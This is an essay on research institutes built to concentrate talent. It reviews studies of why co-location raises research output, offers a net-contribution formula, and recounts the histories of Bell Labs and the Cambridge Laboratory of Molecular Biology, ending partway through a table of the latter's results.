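# Research institutes built to concentrate talent: Bell Labs to AI alignment institutes

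## How an institute is supposed to raise research output, and how to tell whether it did

A research institute is an organization whose main business is research rather than teaching or manufacturing. Many institutes grow slowly out of university departments or company workshops. Others begin with a founder or funder who believes that a new problem needs able people in one building and sets out to hire them. The usual model is Bell Labs, founded in 1925 as the research laboratory of the American telephone monopoly. Narayanamurti and Tsao note in *Three Common Misconceptions About the Nature and Nurture of Research* that calls to bring it back are common. Later founders copied it or designed their institutes in opposition to it, in fields from molecular biology to theoretical physics. Since 2000, some have done the same for alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their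 developers and users intend.

An agglomeration is a gathering of people and equipment in one place that is expected to raise what each person achieves. Cities are the standard example, and most of them grew without a plan. An institute created to get the same benefit for research is an engineered agglomeration. To judge one, it helps to know why working in one place should raise what people achieve and how to tell whether it has.

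### Why gather researchers in one place

Duranton and Puga (2003), in *Micro-Foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies*, sorted the possible benefits of a city into sharing, matching and learning. The same categories apply to institutes. Researchers share equipment and support staff that no single group could afford, find collaborators who suit them, and learn things through daily contact that nobody has written down.

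The value of sharing equipment depends on whether the equipment is for sale. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied about a hundred fires, crimes, malfunctions and natural disasters that damaged laboratories in Europe and North America. They matched each of 244 affected laboratory heads to a similar scientist elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers on average (18% fewer when weighted by impact), and twenty years later they showed no sign of recovery. The lasting harm came from losing things the scientists had made themselves. After a 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, one scientist said that the lost genetic strains had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment that a supplier could replace had lower output for two years at most. A founder who buys good standard equipment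 therefore probably offers recruits less than one who pays people to build tools that nobody sells.

Scientists seem to matter more to research output than facilities do. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissal of scientists under the Nazis with the wartime bombing of universities. Losing a tenth of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted. Losing a tenth of its facilities lowered output by a quarter as much, and the effect faded.

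The evidence is cleanest for matching. Researchers normally choose their neighbours, so the fact that neighbours work together proves little. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied a case where they had little choice. Asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris forced laboratories to move in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice. Becoming neighbours made two laboratories 3.5 times as likely to collaborate, and most of the effect came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Their joint papers were also 1.36 times as likely to be in the most-cited quarter, although neighbours produced more weak papers too, presumably because a marginal idea is easier to try with a neighbour. Catalini also cites an experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues (2017) put randomly chosen scientists from one university in a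 room for 90 minutes. This raised the chance that two of them would apply for a grant together by 75%, from a very low base.

Founders talk most about learning by daily contact, the benefit of concentration that economists understand least. Puga (2009), in *The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies*, judged that the field had good models of sharing and matching but no deep understanding of learning. The best-known evidence that such learning matters comes from Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), who analysed 20 million papers in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*. They call a paper disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. Of papers by teams in a single city, 28% were disruptive, against 22% when the authors worked more than 600 kilometres apart. The gap shrinks to 20.4% against 19.5% once the comparison allows for field, period,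 team size and the individual authors. A more telling result is that when the same scientist switched from a local team to a remote one, the chance of having helped to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%. But a local team here means one in a single city, so these results do not show the effect of working on the same corridor.

There is also evidence that good colleagues don't raise a scientist's output. In an earlier study, Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts in Germany after the government dismissed many of their colleagues in 1933. He found no sign that those who stayed published less as a result, even where the departed colleagues were very good. His later study did find that losing stars hurt a department badly, which he attributes to stars attracting other successful scientists. An eminent founding scientist may therefore help an institute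 more by attracting others than by talking with colleagues. But joint work was rarer in the 1930s, so the result may not apply to fields where every project needs a team.

### What a founder has to decide

Founders who agree on all of this still build very different institutes. The list below gives the main choices and the extremes of each.

| Choice | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problems | Each scientist | The director, or the parent organization (the company, university, state body or foundation that pays and can close the place) |
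| Who pays, and for how long | Internal funding: the institute's own money, promised for years | Outside grants that each scientist must keep winning |
| Size of groups | A group leader (the scientist who runs a group) with a few assistants | Dozens of people under one leader |
| Residents or visitors | Researchers based at the institute | Researchers employed elsewhere who come for days or months |
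| Support for tools | Specialist staff who build and maintain them | Each group looks after itself |
| Contact with users of the results | Users in the same organization, or next door | Publication only |
| How work ends | A fixed term: a closing date set in advance | Work goes on until money or interest runs out |

Several of these conflict. Small groups let a leader keep doing hands-on research, but they give up a known source of output. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues (2022) traced the higher productivity of elite American universities largely to professors having more funded students and postdoctoral researchers, and not to greater talent. An institute that caps the size of its groups has to replace that labour by sharing technical staff or getting groups to work together.

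The choice between residents and visitors depends on how long people need to be near each other. In Paris, neighbouring laboratories kept collaborating after building work separated them. Clancy, who summarizes research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes from such evidence that closeness matters a great deal for starting a working relationship and much less for maintaining it. Short visits could therefore start many of the same collaborations at a fraction of the cost of permanent posts. They would provide less of the other benefits of being close, since the separated laboratories' joint papers were less likely to be among the most cited, and their lines of research diverged.

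Money and control are harder to study in this way, because nobody assigns them by chance. A parent organization that uses an institute's results can supply good problems and test the answers quickly, but it can also demand something useful by next year. Long internal funding protects scientists from that pressure, but also protects failing projects, which is the argument for a fixed term.

### What counts as a breakthrough

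Institutes advertise their prizes, citations and reputation, but all three are poor guides to whether an institute raised research output. A prize rewards a few named people, often decades late, and may pass over whoever built the instrument. Citations can be misleading. In the data of Lin and colleagues, papers by distant teams were cited more on average but were less often disruptive. Reputation is an even weaker guide. Chiarelli, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *The impact and reach of the World Premier International Research Center Initiative*, surveyed the standing of 13 Japanese research centres, in a study commissioned by the body that runs the programme. Such a survey can show that people have heard of a centre, but not whether its researchers did more or better work because of it. Expert review is not conclusive either. Ida and Fukuzawa, in *Effects of Large-Scale Research Funding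 Programs*, estimated the effect of large Japanese grants on papers and citations, and their results differed from the peer reviewers' assessments.

The disruption measure can also undervalue useful research. It runs from −1 to 1, and the 1953 paper by Watson and Crick on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, in the top 1%. The 2001 paper on the human genome, which Watson also co-wrote, scores −0.017, in the bottom 6%, even though the genome sequence let a great many biologists do things they could not do before.

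"Breakthrough" therefore means here a result or tool that changed what other researchers could do, judged by its later use rather than the institute's own claims. The structure of DNA and the genome sequence qualify, but a much-praised demonstration that nobody used does not.

### Why a list of breakthroughs is not enough

An institute with a long list of real breakthroughs may simply have hired people who would have made them anywhere. The part of its output that these people would have produced elsewhere is the selection effect, and it is largest where the founder recruited best.

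Economists separate an institution's effect on output from the talent of its scientists by following scientists who move. In *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, Chandra and Xu (2025) applied this method to nearly 40,000 life scientists and attributed 50 to 60% of the difference in average output between institutions to the institutions themselves. At that rate, a scientist who moved to an institution with 20% higher average output would produce 10 to 12% more. The presence of star researchers accounted for about two-thirds of the institutional effect. Funding also mattered, but the size of the surrounding research cluster did not. Scientists who left for weaker institutions lost the advantage, so a few years at a good institute may not raise a scientist's output for a whole career.

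Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, reached a similar view of computer science using a different method. They paired new professors who had trained at similarly prestigious universities and published similar amounts before being hired. Across 194 pairs, the professor hired by the more prestigious department published an average of 5.1 more papers in the first five years, but that professor published more in only 57% of the pairs. Way and colleagues concede that hiring committees may also have noticed promise that does not show in a publication list.

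A large study points the other way. In *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, Yan and Ni (2026) followed 11,535 professors who changed American universities between 2011 and 2020. Many were already publishing more each year before they moved, and their later output stayed within about 5% of a projection of that growth. Moving to a more prestigious university brought no lasting gain in papers or citations, but the share of new collaborators rose by roughly two percentage points after professors moved.

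These results disagree, which may be partly because the researchers compared different things. Yan and Ni ranked universities by prestige across all fields, whereas Chandra and Xu ranked institutions by output in leading journals in the life sciences, where laboratories and equipment matter more. Projecting a rising career forward in a straight line also sets a demanding standard for the years after a move. The place effect could be close to nothing or more than half, depending on the field and the measure. All three studies mainly cover established institutions, so they provide little direct evidence about a new institute with an unusual design.

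Selection also affects which institutes founders learn from, because the famous ones they study are survivors. *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) shows how this can mislead them. A risky practice produces some spectacular successes and some disasters. The organizations that fail close and drop out of view, so among those still standing the practice looks like a cause of success, even if it does not improve average performance. Concentrating resources on a few bets, the central idea of these institutes, is one of the practices this bias makes look better than it is. Krakovsky (2004), in an account of the work for Stanford's business school, repeats Denrell's example for students that all successful executives brush their teeth. Similarly, great laboratories had free scientists and a strong director, but we can't tell whether that helped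 without finding out how many forgotten laboratories had them too.

A more direct check is whether the work would have been done elsewhere in the same period if the institute had not existed. Rubin and O'Shea call this the deletion test in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, and are confident that their own biology campus passes. An outsider can look for rivals. If two other groups were months from the same result, the institute brought it forward by a few months. If nobody else was trying, the institute may have brought the result forward by a decade, or it may have done something that nobody else thought worth doing, so the test must be combined with evidence of later use. Passing the test also does not show that the money was well spent.

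### Net contribution

A simple formula puts these pieces together:

Net contribution = A − E + G − M

A is what the institute's people achieve there, and E is what the same people would have achieved elsewhere. M is what the same money would have bought otherwise. G is the gain to outsiders, such as users of the institute's tools, minus any losses to them. In an earlier version of their study, *Where Discovery Happens* (2025), Chandra and Xu offer tentative evidence that when a star leaves, the output of coauthors who stay behind falls. However, the old employer can hire someone to fill the vacancy.

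Suppose an institute hires 40 scientists from universities, and they make 20 breakthroughs in ten years (all numbers here are invented). Forty ordinary university scientists would make 10, but the recruits were already better than ordinary, so visitors who conclude that the institute's design doubled output overestimate its effect. If half of the gap comes from the place and half from the people, the recruits would have made 15 breakthroughs at their universities. The universities fill the 40 vacancies with slightly weaker candidates, who make 8 breakthroughs, and outsiders make 2 more with the institute's tools, so G is 10. The institute's budget could instead have paid for 80 additional university scientists, who would have made 16 breakthroughs.

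20 − 15 + 10 − 16 = −1

Despite the institute's excellent record, the total is −1, so the world is very slightly worse off for it. If the institute had no effect on its recruits, as Yan and Ni's results would suggest, E rises to 20 and the total falls to −6. If instead outsiders had used the tools to make 12 breakthroughs rather than 2, the total would be +9, even though the institute's own count would be the same.

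## Bell Labs, 1925 to the present: research attached to a telephone monopoly

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran nearly all of the American telephone network. It owned most of the local telephone companies, the long-distance lines and the Western Electric Company, whose factories made the equipment. In 1925 AT&T and Western Electric turned Western Electric's engineering department into a jointly owned company, Bell Telephone Laboratories, to do research and development for the whole group, known as the Bell System. In 1956 the group held 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of its local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Bell Labs therefore belonged to a group that had very few competitors and that made, bought and used what the Labs' engineers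 designed.

Its scientists' achievements include building the first transistor, founding information theory and writing the Unix operating system. Nokia (2025), the present owner, counts ten Nobel Prizes for work done at Bell Labs, while Gertner (2026), in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, counts 11. Both count prizes rather than people, so the prize shared by the transistor's three inventors counts once. The difference probably comes from how closely a winner must have been connected to Bell. Nokia's ten include the 2023 chemistry prize of Louis Brus, whom Nokia describes as a former researcher. Gertner does not list his 11, but the extra one may be John Hopfield's share of the 2024 physics prize, for work he published in 1982 while he had posts at both Bell and a university.

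### How the laboratory worked

Most people at Bell Labs developed equipment. The labs had more than 14,000 employees in 1965 and more than 24,000 in 1981, but only about 6% worked in the Research Area, the department for fundamental science (Noll, 2015, *Memories*). A colleague's foreword to the book puts the share at 10%. Research took about 12% of the budget, more than the Research Area's share of staff, because some development departments also did research. In the mid-1960s, that was about 0.3% of the Bell System's revenue.

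Telephone customers could not switch to another company, and regulators set prices so that AT&T recovered its costs and earned a fixed return. Watzinger and colleagues point out that AT&T therefore had little reason to cut research. Research funding was also steady. In *Mervin Joe Kelly*, a memoir of the man who did most to shape the laboratory, Pierce (1975) argued that researchers had far better conditions in a company that sold a service than in manufacturing, where markets and revenues fluctuate.

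Kelly, a physicist, became director of research in 1936 and was president from 1951 to 1959. He described the technical work at Bell Labs as having three parts, in an account that Pierce quotes at length. In research and fundamental development, scientists worked without a schedule, looking for new knowledge and materials and taking new devices far enough to learn what they could do. Systems engineering, with about 10% of the technical staff, decided which new systems the company should develop, what they should do and what they should cost. Specific development then designed those systems to a strict timetable, from a laboratory model to a field-trial version to a design that Western Electric could manufacture.

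Kelly recruited systems engineers from research, development and telephone operations, and expected them to stay in close contact with all three. They compared what the network needed with what scientists already knew how to do. If existing knowledge was enough, they drew up a development project, and if not, they had a well-defined research problem. Kelly's example was the Nike anti-aircraft missile. The planning study found that engineers already knew enough to develop everything except one part of the radar, so the main project began only after researchers had solved that part. Kelly had seen other large military projects try to save time by running research and development together, and he thought this had slowed them down.

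Most research at Bell Labs probably did not begin this way. Kelly wanted his scientists to have the same freedom as university researchers, and in his account the systems engineers mainly chose among things that research had already made possible. He also gave the department its final form only in 1948, after the invention of the transistor, although AT&T had made similar studies for years. Before that, Kelly himself often connected the science to the network's problems.

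Professional managers looked after budgets, workshops and typists so that scientists did not have to. At Murray Hill, the New Jersey campus to which most of the staff moved in the 1940s, Kelly spread departments apart so that people would meet and argue on their way across the site. This may also have discouraged some collaboration, since Catalini found in Paris that researchers are less likely to start working together if their laboratories are far apart. In 1943 Kelly proposed that the last stage of development take place away from the central campus, in branch laboratories at Western Electric's factories, where engineers could finish a design beside the people who would manufacture it.

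Pierce, who worked under Kelly, warned that this organization needed an exceptional leader. He thought that under a weak one, research easily drifts from the company's purpose, and systems engineers lose touch with both the science and the network.

### The transistor

The transistor is the best case for this design. Long-distance telephone lines need amplifiers at intervals, and in the 1930s these were vacuum tubes, which used a lot of power and eventually burned out. Kelly knew the problem well from running vacuum tube development before he became director of research. Pierce credits his group with lengthening the life of a telephone tube from 1,000 hours to 80,000.

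During the Depression most universities and companies could not afford to hire, but Kelly could. On a visit to MIT he offered a job to William Shockley, a young physicist, and made him decide on the spot. Shockley later said that Kelly's push for new telephone devices, together with new theories about how copper oxide conducts electricity, led him to design a structure that would have worked as a transistor. But he had no working device before the war.

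Bell's scientists then learned more about semiconductors from radar work. These are materials, such as germanium and silicon, that conduct electricity very differently when they contain traces of other elements. The war also convinced Kelly that the next generation of electronics would be too complex for physicists alone, so he put together a group that included chemists, materials specialists and circuit engineers. In December 1947 two of its members, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, amplified a signal with a small piece of germanium. Shockley followed with a different design, and the three shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics.

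It took several more years to make transistors cheaply and in quantity. Kelly immediately set up a separate fundamental development group, close to the discoverers, to learn what engineers would need to know to design transistors for particular uses. Western Electric made the transistors at a plant in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Germanium was rare and performed poorly when hot, so Morris Tanenbaum, a Bell researcher, looked for a way to use silicon. In March 1955, he made a working transistor with silicon that his metallurgist colleagues had specially prepared, and he wrote in his notebook that night that it would be easy to manufacture. In Gertner's account, transistors went first into hearing aids, then into military equipment and the telephone network, and later into small radios and computers.

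The government had been suing AT&T as a monopolist since 1949, and the company's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by keeping transistor technology to themselves. In April 1952 they invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day course on how transistors worked, which included a visit to the Allentown plant. Thirty of the companies then took licences, each paying $25,000 in advance against future royalties.

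Bell Labs lost several of its transistor researchers. According to PBS (1999), Kelly was warned that Bardeen was frustrated working under Shockley but never stepped in, and Bardeen left for the University of Illinois. Gordon Teal, who had found a way to improve the transistor's performance, joined Texas Instruments in 1953, and Shockley left in 1956 to start his own company in California. These departures hurt Bell Labs but helped spread what its researchers had learned. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, traced the growth of Silicon Valley to such departures and to Bell's liberal licensing.

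Without Bell Labs, someone else would probably have invented the transistor soon afterward. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker independently built a similar device in Paris in 1948. But the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who worked at Bell Labs, recalls in *The decline of unfettered research* (1995) that other laboratories needed several years to acquire enough expertise to contribute much. Bell Labs may have brought forward the first transistor by only a few months, but the knowledge of how to make and use transistors by much longer.

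### Information theory, and what the laboratory missed

Bell's other great result of the late 1940s came about quite differently. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at the laboratory, published a general theory of communication that he had worked out largely alone. He measured information by how uncertain the receiver is before a message arrives. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in a message, in bits, is

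H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ...)

The result of tossing a fair coin carries 1 bit. If the coin comes up heads 90% of the time, the receiver can usually guess the result, and it carries only 0.47 bits on average. Shannon also proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate, its capacity. Below that rate, suitable coding can make errors as rare as the engineers like, and above it no coding can. For a line with a bandwidth of B cycles per second, a signal of power S and random noise of power N, the capacity in bits per second is

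C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 cycles per second and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can therefore carry about 30,000 bits per second. Engineers took decades to get near such limits. Odlyzko noted in 1995 that modems, which send data over telephone lines, commonly ran at 28,800 bits per second.

Shannon did not need a mixed team, a factory or a prototype. Bell gave him a salary, freedom, a subject, and colleagues such as Harry Nyquist, whose earlier work on telegraph signals he built on. A laboratory that allowed only research like the transistor project, in which a team worked toward a device, would probably have had no place for him.

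Bell Labs made expensive mistakes despite its closeness to the telephone network. In the 1960s its engineers developed the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen for video calls, which Gertner calls too expensive and clunky for its day. The systems engineers were supposed to work out what customers needed and at what cost, so the Picturephone was a failure at something the lab was designed to do well.

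Bell's managers also saw no value in the Arpanet, the government-funded computer network that led to the internet. Telephone networks then kept a circuit open for the whole length of a call. The Arpanet cut messages into small packets that shared lines with other traffic, which suits computers because they send data in bursts. People who had spent their careers improving circuits for voice calls were perhaps the least likely to want a network that didn't use them. If so, the telephone network, which was the source of many good problems for Bell's scientists, also limited which problems the company's managers took seriously.

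### What distinguished the best engineers

In the mid-1980s managers at Bell Labs wanted to know why a few of their engineers achieved ten or twenty times as much as the others, when nearly all had excellent degrees. They brought in Robert Kelley, a business-school professor and consultant, who worked with Janet Caplan and Dick Hayes. *Stars Are Made, Not Born* (Kelley 1998) describes their study. The researchers asked managers and engineers to name the stars. The two groups agreed on only half of the names, and the researchers counted only those people as stars. They then gave 200 stars and average performers two days of tests on 45 factors that people at Bell thought important, including intelligence, creativity, ambition and social skills. After four months of analysis they found no appreciable difference between the stars and the rest.

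Kelley concluded that stars differ in how they work. For example, they build reliable connections to experts who can help them and take on useful tasks outside their job descriptions. The evidence for this is weaker than for the negative result, because the idea came from a discussion with executives who already knew which engineers were the stars. Kelley also had a book and training to sell.

Bell had already hired for intelligence and drive, so its engineers may have differed too little on these traits for the tests to identify the stars. Similarly, height may be a poor guide to who is the best player on a professional basketball team, even though the team needs tall players. The study suggests that once everyone was very able, choosing recruits with even higher test scores would not have helped much, but it does not show that talent was unimportant to Bell Labs.

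Manson's *Bell Labs' Productivity Mystery* repeats a related story from Gertner's book on the laboratory. Lawyers in the patent department looked for what the most productive staff had in common, and found only that those with the most patents often had breakfast or lunch with Nyquist, who was good at asking questions. The story fits the idea that researchers learn from daily contact, but the lawyers would have found the same pattern if productive people simply liked eating together.

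### What happened when anyone could use the patents

The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, because the two together kept competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied for AT&T. The 1956 settlement, known as a consent decree, left the Bell System whole but required AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Of these, 58% had their main use outside telecommunications, partly because of Bell's war work and partly because of its basic research.

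Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to measure how much the patents had held back other inventors. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so the researchers compared citations to 4,533 older Bell patents with citations to about 70,000 patents of other owners, matched by year, technical field and number of earlier citations. The two sets gained citations at the same pace until 1954. From 1955, when companies could already expect the decree, until 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than they would have without it. Small, young firms and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and everyone else by 6%.

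General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America already exchanged patents with Bell, so the decree excluded them from the free licences. A fourth company had a similar arrangement. If Bell's technology had simply become more useful in those years, these four should have cited its patents more than before. They did not, which makes the result more convincing.

The researchers found no increase in telecommunications, the industry the government had meant to open up. A new firm could now use Bell's patents to make a better telephone, but Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) report the same finding and describe the gain in other industries as lasting.

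The transistor was a special case because its licensing began earlier. Citations to the transistor group's patents rose by 52% from 1953, after the first licences, and did not jump again when royalties fell to zero in 1956. This suggests that being able to get a licence and learn the technique mattered more than the price. Watzinger and colleagues concede that the 52% may be too high, because no other patents of the time were really comparable.

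In terms of net contribution, the decree raised G, the gain to outsiders, with little loss to the laboratory's own output. Bell kept patenting nearly as much as before, although its patents shifted towards telecommunications. Government lawyers therefore deserve part of the credit for what the world got from Bell Labs. If AT&T had been free to keep its patents to itself, the same scientists could have made the same inventions, but other companies would have done less with them.

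### The break-up and the decline of free research

The government sued again in 1974, and this time it succeeded. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies but kept Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The local companies set up their own research organization. AT&T split again in 1996, and Bell Labs went with the equipment business to a new company, Lucent. The French company Alcatel took over Lucent in 2006, and Nokia now owns the laboratory.

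A few years after the break-up, the National Science Foundation asked Noll to measure its effects. He found that the successor laboratories' combined funding and staff had held up well, though he worried about the future. The long decline in staff, budget and purpose came later. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that telecommunications patents by American inventors rose by 19% after the break-up because of companies with no connection to Bell. Bell's successors took out fewer patents but produced as many top inventions as before.

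Odlyzko, who was still at Bell Labs in 1995, thought that short-sighted managers and pressure from Wall Street explained too little of the decline in "unfettered" research, in which scientists choose their own problems without having to show that the work is relevant to their employer. Such research was disappearing from nearly all industrial laboratories, including those of companies with very different policies. If it had been the best way to run a laboratory, he argued, the companies that kept it should have outperformed the others. Investors were not always impatient, either. They had just valued Netscape, a web browser maker with sales of under $20 million and no profits, at $2 billion. He also doubted that the end of the Cold War was to blame, since cuts in military research should have made scientists cheaper to hire for civilian work.

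Odlyzko thought research had changed because it had been so successful. There was far more of it, so a discovery gave its owner a much shorter lead. After the transistor, rivals needed years to catch up. When IBM scientists announced a new class of superconductors in the 1980s, other laboratories made important further discoveries within weeks. Existing technology was also improving quickly and predictably. If computer chips double in power every 18 months, a way to make them 25% faster gains only about six months, and is worthless if it delays the next chip by longer than that.

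His last argument concerns the return on knowledge that companies already had. Optical amplifiers took about 20 years to go from an idea to regular use. To a company that can earn 10% a year on other investments, a dollar that arrives in 20 years is worth 15 cents today. To one that can earn 50% a year by building products from existing knowledge, that dollar is worth 0.03 cents. Odlyzko used 50% only as an illustration, but even at lower rates, the better a company's immediate opportunities are, the harder it is to justify research that will pay off in 20 years.

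These arguments explain why so many companies cut free research at about the same time, which the break-up of one company cannot. But the break-up is still relevant. AT&T had few rivals before 1984, so it mattered much less to AT&T that rivals could copy a discovery within weeks. Odlyzko admitted that he had left out most of the opposing case, and later that month he gave more of it in a shorter article, *We still need unfettered research*.

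### Money, war, talent or problems

AT&T's monopoly made Bell Labs possible. It let engineers stay with an idea such as the cellular telephone from the late 1940s until the first trials in the late 1970s, although regulation caused some of that delay. But Gertner notes that other telephone companies around the world did not support work like Shannon's. Even at AT&T, funding was not automatic. Kelly twice handed in his resignation because he thought important work was short of funds, and both times he got the money.

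War work only partly explains Bell Labs' success. The war gave Bell's scientists new materials, experience of large mixed teams and a good customer, but it did the same for many other American laboratories. Kelly had also hired Shockley and set him looking for new devices before the war began, and war work can't explain Unix, which dates from 1969.

Talent accounts for more of Bell Labs' record. According to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, the physicists Robert Millikan and Albert Michelson taught a steady stream of University of Chicago students who went to work for the Bell System. They included Kelly, as well as the laboratory's first president and first research director. In 1950 Bell Labs had only about 1% of the country's scientists and engineers, but they included four future Nobel laureates in physics. A good part of its record must therefore be a selection effect.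 That effect was probably smaller than usual for the people Kelly hired in the 1930s, because few other employers could have given them the chance to do research, so E in the formula for net contribution was low. A founder can't expect the same advantage when hiring outside a depression.

Arno Penzias, one of Bell's Nobel laureates, told Gertner that Bell's "problem-rich environment" was what mattered. His own career is an example. In 1964 he and Robert Wilson were using an antenna that Bell had built for satellite communication, and could not get rid of a faint background noise. It turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang. Penzias's explanation fits the transistor well, and it also explains why so much of Bell's research ended up in use, which money and talent do not. Tanenbaum knew what the factories could make and what the network needed, so he could see at once that his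 silicon transistor was worth having. Xerox PARC, Janelia and the new laboratories of the 2020s could all copy Bell's research freedom and good support staff, but none of them had a national telephone network to improve.

The same monopoly kept outsiders from working on those problems. Freeing Bell's patents did not increase invention in telecommunications while AT&T controlled the market, but invention there increased after the government broke up the company. These losses count against G, so Bell Labs' net contribution was smaller than its list of breakthroughs suggests. It was surely still very large, since that list includes the transistor and information theory.

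## The Cambridge Laboratory of Molecular Biology from 1947, and studies of what discovery-rich laboratories share

The Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge, England, belongs to the Medical Research Council (MRC), the public body that funds medical research in Britain. About 60 scientists, students and visitors worked there when its first building opened in 1962. MRC LMB's *Nobel Prizes* lists 12 prizes for the work of its scientists, slightly more than Bell Labs has won. The LMB had no equivalent of the national telephone network that supplied Bell Labs with problems, or of the thousands of engineers who turned Bell Labs' discoveries into equipment. A founder without a monopoly can copy the LMB more easily than Bell Labs, and the designers of Janelia, an American biology campus, took it as one of their models.

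### From two researchers to a laboratory

Max Perutz, a chemist from Vienna, came to Cambridge in 1936 and soon began studying haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Biologists knew that proteins drive the chemical reactions in cells, but they knew almost nothing about how proteins are built. The one promising method was X-ray crystallography, in which scientists pass X-rays through a crystal and calculate the positions of its atoms from how the rays scatter. It had worked for table salt, but haemoglobin was much harder because each molecule has thousands of atoms.

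For ten years Perutz had no secure post. Perutz (1996) recalls in *The Medical Research Council, Laboratory of Molecular Biology* that a Rockefeller Foundation grant saved his career after Germany annexed Austria and his money ran out. The foundation later decided that the university should pay him, but the university was slow to do so, and he was left without a job. His colleague John Kendrew had a grant for only two years. In October 1947 the MRC rescued them both by setting up a research unit for them in the university's physics department.

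The group grew from four people in 1950 to about 40 in 1960, according to the American Crystallographic Association. Early recruits included Francis Crick, a physicist, and James Watson, a young American biologist. In the late 1950s a Soviet delegation asked Perutz how he had planned such a successful team. They were disappointed to hear that it had grown haphazardly and that he let people do what interested them. The laboratory expanded deliberately in 1962, when the new building brought Perutz's unit together with Fred Sanger's group from the university's biochemistry department and two smaller groups from London colleges.

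Sanger had already won a Nobel Prize, so a good deal of the new laboratory's record must be due to selection. This is probably less true of the early unit, because hardly anyone else would have paid Perutz and Kendrew to study proteins in 1947. E in the formula for net contribution was therefore low, as it was for the physicists Bell Labs hired in the Depression.

The MRC also had to be patient. An X-ray pattern shows how strong each scattered ray is, but not how the peaks of one ray line up with those of another, and without that nobody can calculate the structure. In the 1950s Perutz found that he could recover the missing information by attaching heavy atoms to the protein and comparing the patterns with and without them. In 1959 he and his colleagues determined the structure of haemoglobin, 22 years after his first X-ray work on it. Perutz gives much of the credit to Harold Himsworth,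 who ran the MRC from 1949 to 1968 and supported the unit for years when it had few results and only a faint hope of helping medicine.

### How Perutz ran the laboratory

Perutz persuaded the MRC to make him chairman of a governing board rather than director. The other members were Crick, Kendrew and Sanger. The board met only for major decisions and never told scientists what to work on. It tried to attract or keep talented young people and let them work freely. Perutz spent most of his time on his own research, and thought that seeing the chairman at the bench raised morale. Research groups were small. In 1962 the laboratory had about 30 scientists on the MRC's payroll and roughly as many students, postdoctoral researchers and visitors combined.

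Nearly all the laboratory's money came from the Medical Research Council (MRC). Perutz dealt directly with Himsworth rather than with a committee. Half a century later the MRC still provided over 80% of the budget in five-year terms, almost £170 million for 2012 to 2017, according to *Building for the future* by the laboratory's director (Pelham, 2013). The laboratory did not divide this into fixed budgets for each group, so it could move money to whatever work needed it. Because the MRC set the budget after reviewing the laboratory as a whole, the groups also had much more reason to help each other than scientists who compete for separate grants.

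Perutz thought the technical staff were just as important. Soon after 1947 he and Kendrew had the MRC pay for an engineer, who designed an X-ray tube with a beam ten times as strong as any on the market. Perutz believed that this tube and cameras bought in America made the first protein structures possible. Nobody sold such a tube, so it was the kind of tool that Baruffaldi and Gaessler found scientists could not easily replace. The 1962 building therefore had large mechanical and electronic workshops, as a physics laboratory would, and an engineer who repaired instruments on the spot.

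In Perutz's experience, laboratories often failed because their scientists never talked to each other. He had the LMB's scientists share instruments, partly to save money and partly to make them talk. His wife, Gisela, managed the canteen for over 20 years and made sure the food was good enough to bring people in for coffee, lunch and tea. Crick started an annual week of seminars where everyone heard about each other's work. When the LMB moved to a building twice the size in 2013, its planners kept the same number of scientists on each corridor as in 1962.

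### What came out of it

The table gives the best-known results, with dates from MRC LMB's *History of the LMB*.

| Result | Year | Nobel Prize |
|---|---|---|
| First full chemical sequence of a protein, insulin | 1951 | 1958 |
| Double-helix structure of DNA | 1953 | 1962 |
| First detailed protein structures, myoglobin and haemoglobin | 1959 | 1962 |
| Monoclonal antibodies, a way to make one chosen antibody in quantity | 1975 | 1984 |
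| A method for reading the sequence of DNA | 1977 | 1980 |
| Complete record of how a worm embryo's cells divide | 1983 | 2002 |
| First high-resolution protein structure from a frozen sample in an electron microscope | 1990 | 2017 |
| Selecting antibodies by displaying them on viruses | 1990 | 2018 |
| Structure of half of the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine | 2000 | 2009 |

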